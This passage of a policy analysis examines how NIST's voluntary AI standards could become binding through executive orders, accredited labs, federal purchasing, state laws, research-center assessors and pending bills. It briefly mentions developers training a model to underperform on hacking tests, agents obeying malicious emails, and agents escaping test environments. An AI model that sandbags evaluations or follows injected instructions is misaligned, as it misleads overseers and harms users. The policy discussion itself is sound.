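The government wants to change this. The institute's extra £120 million is partly for developing technical standards, and Burnham has promised that it will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. These may be principles for governments to endorse rather than procedures a laboratory could follow. If the institute wants procedures, it will have to persuade companies and other countries to agree on a text, which NIST's staff have far more practice doing.

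## How do voluntary standards and tests come to bind developers?

NIST cannot make anyone follow its documents, but presidents, federal buyers and state legislatures can, and they often have. To hold a frontier developer to a level of safety this way, they would need a test that gives stable results, a passing score, people qualified to run the test and someone able to punish failure.

### An order to federal agencies

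NIST's Cybersecurity Framework began as voluntary advice. President Obama asked for it in February 2013 to help the companies that run power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure, and NIST published it a year later. It grouped security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. In May 2017 President Trump ordered every federal agency to use it. Agencies had 90 days to report to the Department of Homeland Security and the White House budget office on how they managed their risks.

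The order required agencies to use the framework but did not make it stricter. Like the AI RMF, the framework sets no minimum score, so an agency could comply by working through it and recording which risks it had reduced and which it had accepted.

A president could sign a similar order for the AI RMF now, without a stable test or pass mark, because agencies would only have to use the document. The order would bind the agencies that use AI, but it would affect the companies that train frontier models only through their contracts with those agencies, unless Congress passed a law.

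### Accredited laboratories

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that does the encrypting, such as a chip or a software library. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive unclassified information must use modules that have passed a programme NIST has run with a Canadian agency since 1995. It works in four steps:

1. The vendor hires a private laboratory that NIST has accredited.
2. The laboratory tests the module against a federal standard, FIPS 140-3.
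3. NIST and the Canadian agency review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate if they are satisfied.
4. Agencies check the public list of certificates before they buy.

A vendor whose cryptographic product fails FIPS 140-3 validation is not fined but loses federal sales, which is usually enough incentive to comply. FIPS 140-3 is largely an international consensus standard, ISO/IEC 19790, so vendors selling these products to the government must now follow a standard that was originally voluntary.

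This route depends on the test giving the same result everywhere. An encryption test has only one right answer for a given message and key. Tests of frontier models are less stable. If a rule had barred any model scoring above 22% on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 would have passed on the first score the NIST center published, 21.4%, and failed on the second, 24%.

Certificates also apply to particular versions, so a vendor that changes its code may have to return to the laboratory for retesting. This would be a much greater burden for an AI developer that updates its model every few weeks than it is for a chip maker.

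A certificate does not prove that a product is safe from attack. In 2017 researchers found that some chips certified under this programme produced keys an attacker could work out.

NIST could accredit laboratories to test AI models through the office that already accredits cryptographic testing laboratories. But the office would need settled methods to judge those laboratories by, and NIST's guidance on measuring uplift, for example, is still a draft.

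### Federal purchasing

The NIST center signed a memorandum of understanding in March 2026 with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles shared purchasing for the federal government. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the agreement supports USAi, a platform where agencies can try and adopt AI models. The center is to help agencies evaluate a model's performance and security in their own work, before and after deployment. GSA expects help choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and plans checklists that other agencies can use.

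Neither agency mentions a minimum score or any model that GSA would refuse to offer. So far the memorandum gives buyers information without binding sellers.

Contracts can make a voluntary standard binding. NIST Special Publication 800-171 lists 110 security requirements for companies that hold sensitive government information, and the Pentagon wrote them into its contracts. For years contractors mostly assessed themselves. In November 2025 the Pentagon began phasing in outside assessments for many of them because it no longer trusted their self-assessments. A contractor that lies about following the requirements can face a fraud suit.

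GSA could do something similar for AI without a new law. For example, it might require an agent to resist at least 95% of hijacking attempts in a private test. The center would then have to keep replacing the attacks, and someone would have to justify the 95% threshold when a developer complained.

Purchasing requirements also apply only to the products that agencies buy. For example, no sales contract would have covered the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

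Federal buyers can also punish a developer for reasons unrelated to its test results. CIO Dive reported that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a security risk in March 2026, although the company was letting the center evaluate its models, and that federal judges backed the decision in April. Nick Patience, an analyst quoted in the article, described the center's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI as "political insurance" for corporate buyers. If other buyers think this way, developers could find a voluntary agreement hard to refuse before anyone has set a pass mark, and they would be under pressure to take the tests but not to do well in them.

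### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

California's law requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to CalMatters' summary, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. The amended New York text, on the State Senate's website, uses the same phrase and calls for a detailed description. Neither passage names NIST, but its guidelines would probably count.

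The duty is to describe an approach, so a developer could probably comply by explaining that it had read a NIST guideline and preferred its own method. But these laws also require developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a developer that promises to follow a voluntary document makes it binding on itself. If it writes that it follows NIST's benchmark guidance in every hacking test and then doesn't, the state can seek a penalty. This also gives cautious lawyers a good reason to promise very little.

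California can make federal guidance on incident reports binding more directly. The state's emergency services office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules, if it is at least as strict. A developer that opts for the alternative breaks state law if it fails to comply with that document. The October 2026 incident practices, or a later version, could qualify if they matched California's requirement, generally a report within 15 days.

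NIST's work could also affect which companies the California law covers. The state's technology department must advise the legislature every year on updating the law's definitions to reflect "widely accepted national and international standards" (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company kept its own promises without an outside standard, but would need one to judge whether those promises were good enough. An ISO project that began now would probably finish in 2029 or later, so the first audits are more likely to use NIST guidelines.

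Colorado's 2024 AI act, in its original form, would have given a defence in court to companies that followed the AI RMF and found and fixed a violation themselves. The act mostly covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and legislators postponed it before it took effect. A 2025 Texas law offers a similar defence to companies that follow the Generative AI Profile. Such defences give companies a reason to use NIST's documents, but they share the documents' weakness, since a developer whose agent obeyed 610 of 1,000 malicious emails could still argue that it had followed the AI RMF.

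### Research centers as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists wants outside experts to check the NSA's decisions under Executive Order 14409, which set up the classified hacking tests. It proposes that the Defense Department designate some federally funded research and development centers as independent assessors. These centers are outside the civil service and work for a sponsoring agency under long-term agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* counts 42 of them. The Federation suggests four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These four have secure buildings and the right staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' fees. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in the government's approval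 programme for cloud services.

NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for becoming a "trusted partner". This would suit NIST and help allay the suspicion of favouritism. But the criteria would decide which banks or power companies get early access to a model, and would not set a standard that the model itself must meet.

The plan makes assessors independent of developers but less independent of the government. The Defense Department would choose the assessors who check the work of the NSA, one of its own agencies. A sponsor in the Commerce Department might be better. NIST, which is part of Commerce, already sponsors a research center for cybersecurity, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new center at Commerce to measure and evaluate models. Under either sponsor, assessors could examine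 only what developers agreed to supply, unless Congress changed the law.

### Bills to require testing

Members of Congress have proposed very different answers. The table covers the main ones that bear on NIST or on compulsory testing.

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Who would test or assess | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Nothing, as agreements stay voluntary | The NIST center | None |
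| S. 3952 | Nothing, as testing standards stay voluntary | The NIST center would write the standards | None |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Take part in federal evaluation before deployment | The Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Publish a safety framework and pass audits, with extra checks on the largest | Private organisations, with federal licences for those checking the largest | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
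| Senator Cantwell's principles | Meet NIST standards and undergo continuous testing | The government and outside testers | Undecided |

S. 2938, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make the biggest change to what an evaluator can demand, by letting the Energy Department require a developer's code, training data and model weights. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the senators pressed for a vote after the summer's incidents, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough".

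Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan first circulated a draft bill in June 2026. It would have given the NIST center the new job of licensing private auditors, along with $100 million a year and the power to charge fees, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. Industry resisted the draft's auditing and data-sharing rules, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

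The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, gives the licensing to a new under secretary of commerce instead. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier and open unredacted records to it at any time. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. This power would extend to models that developers use only internally, and could have covered OpenAI's research model.

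The bill's standard for passing is loose, however. Verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill counts $1 billion of property damage in one incident as catastrophic, so a model with $20 billion in expected benefits would pass a simple comparison even if such an incident were certain. The sponsors surely do not intend that, and the under secretary could write stricter minimum requirements, but would have only 180 days to do so. NIST has already spent more than two years on its misuse guideline without finishing it.

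Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, because good practice changes. That is a fair answer to the problem of outdated tests. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the new office will be unprepared and underpowered. It also notes that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold for coverage but not lower it, so a developer that learned to build dangerous models with less computing power might not be covered.

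None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows that the House referred that bill to two committees. Senators separately discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have overridden state laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Two weeks later the talks had stalled, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

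Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats are set to control both chambers (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), which may help Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that she wants NIST's standards to cover loss of control and agents that escape their test environments, neither of which is named in the center's current mission. But President Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, and if he vetoed a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

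### Can one agency measure and another compel?

NIST's defenders have a good precedent for keeping it out of enforcement. It publishes Handbook 44, a code for commercial scales and meters that state officials help write and most states have made law. Under the code, a fuel pump in use may be off by at most 6 cubic inches in a 5-gallon test, or about half a percent. State and local inspectors check the pumps and can shut down a bad one, so NIST keeps the pump makers' trust while drivers still get the fuel they pay for.

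This works because the handbook gives inspectors a number to test against, and because they need no permission to test a pump. Frontier AI has no agreed number yet, and government testers can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets them. So the system this argument relies on could work but mostly does not exist. The argument is stronger against making NIST a regulator than against giving another body the power to compel developers.

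The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which the House Science Committee lists as H.R. 9363, would widen the gap. It would put the center into law for five years and authorise $20 million a year, twice its current funding. The center could publish its evaluations, but it would need a developer's consent to release information the developer supplied. No federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company on related matters.

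If a developer told the center that its own filter misses 30% of dangerous requests, a state regulator could not act on that figure. It is less clear whether the ban covers a flaw that the center's staff found in a model the developer lent them, though the company's lawyers would certainly argue that it does. The law would forbid others to use at least some of NIST's measurements to compel developers.

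Aviation has a better version of this bargain. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally may not use the reports to punish them. Pilots report far more to NASA than they would to the FAA. But the FAA can still inspect aircraft, demand records and ground planes based on what it finds itself. If Congress protected information that developers volunteer to NIST, it would need to give another agency its own way to get information from developers.

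### Would developers keep cooperating?

If a bad result could delay a launch, developers might hand over models later, answer only the questions asked, or even train a model to do badly on a hacking test. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, and suggested that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance. Anthropic still signed the White House's voluntary pact that September. This is only one case, but it suggests that a developer can keep working with the government after a serious penalty.

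Developers may also accept penalties in return for something they want. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed strengthening the center and writing the main state rules into federal law, which would then replace the state rules (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). One national rule is easier to follow than several state ones. ARI and other advocacy groups oppose that trade. In a letter to Senate leaders, they asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go beyond federal law (ARI, 2026).

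The size of the penalty matters too. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day. A fine of $1 million a day is less than 2% of that, and the company might pay it to avoid delaying a popular model. The $10 million fine for defying an emergency order is about 18% of a day's revenue, which would be harder to ignore.

A law that discouraged voluntary cooperation could compel some of it instead. S. 2938 would require developers to give an evaluator their weights and training data, but it could not compel engineers to offer informal tips. Congress could protect that kind of help by letting the center test models privately before release, with no penalty for what it finds, and having a licensed verifier run the formal test later. A developer would then have good reason to let the center search thoroughly, because the formal test could reveal any fault the center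 missed. The confidentiality of the private results would need a time limit, perhaps 90 days, after which the center would have to tell the enforcer about any serious fault the developer had not fixed.
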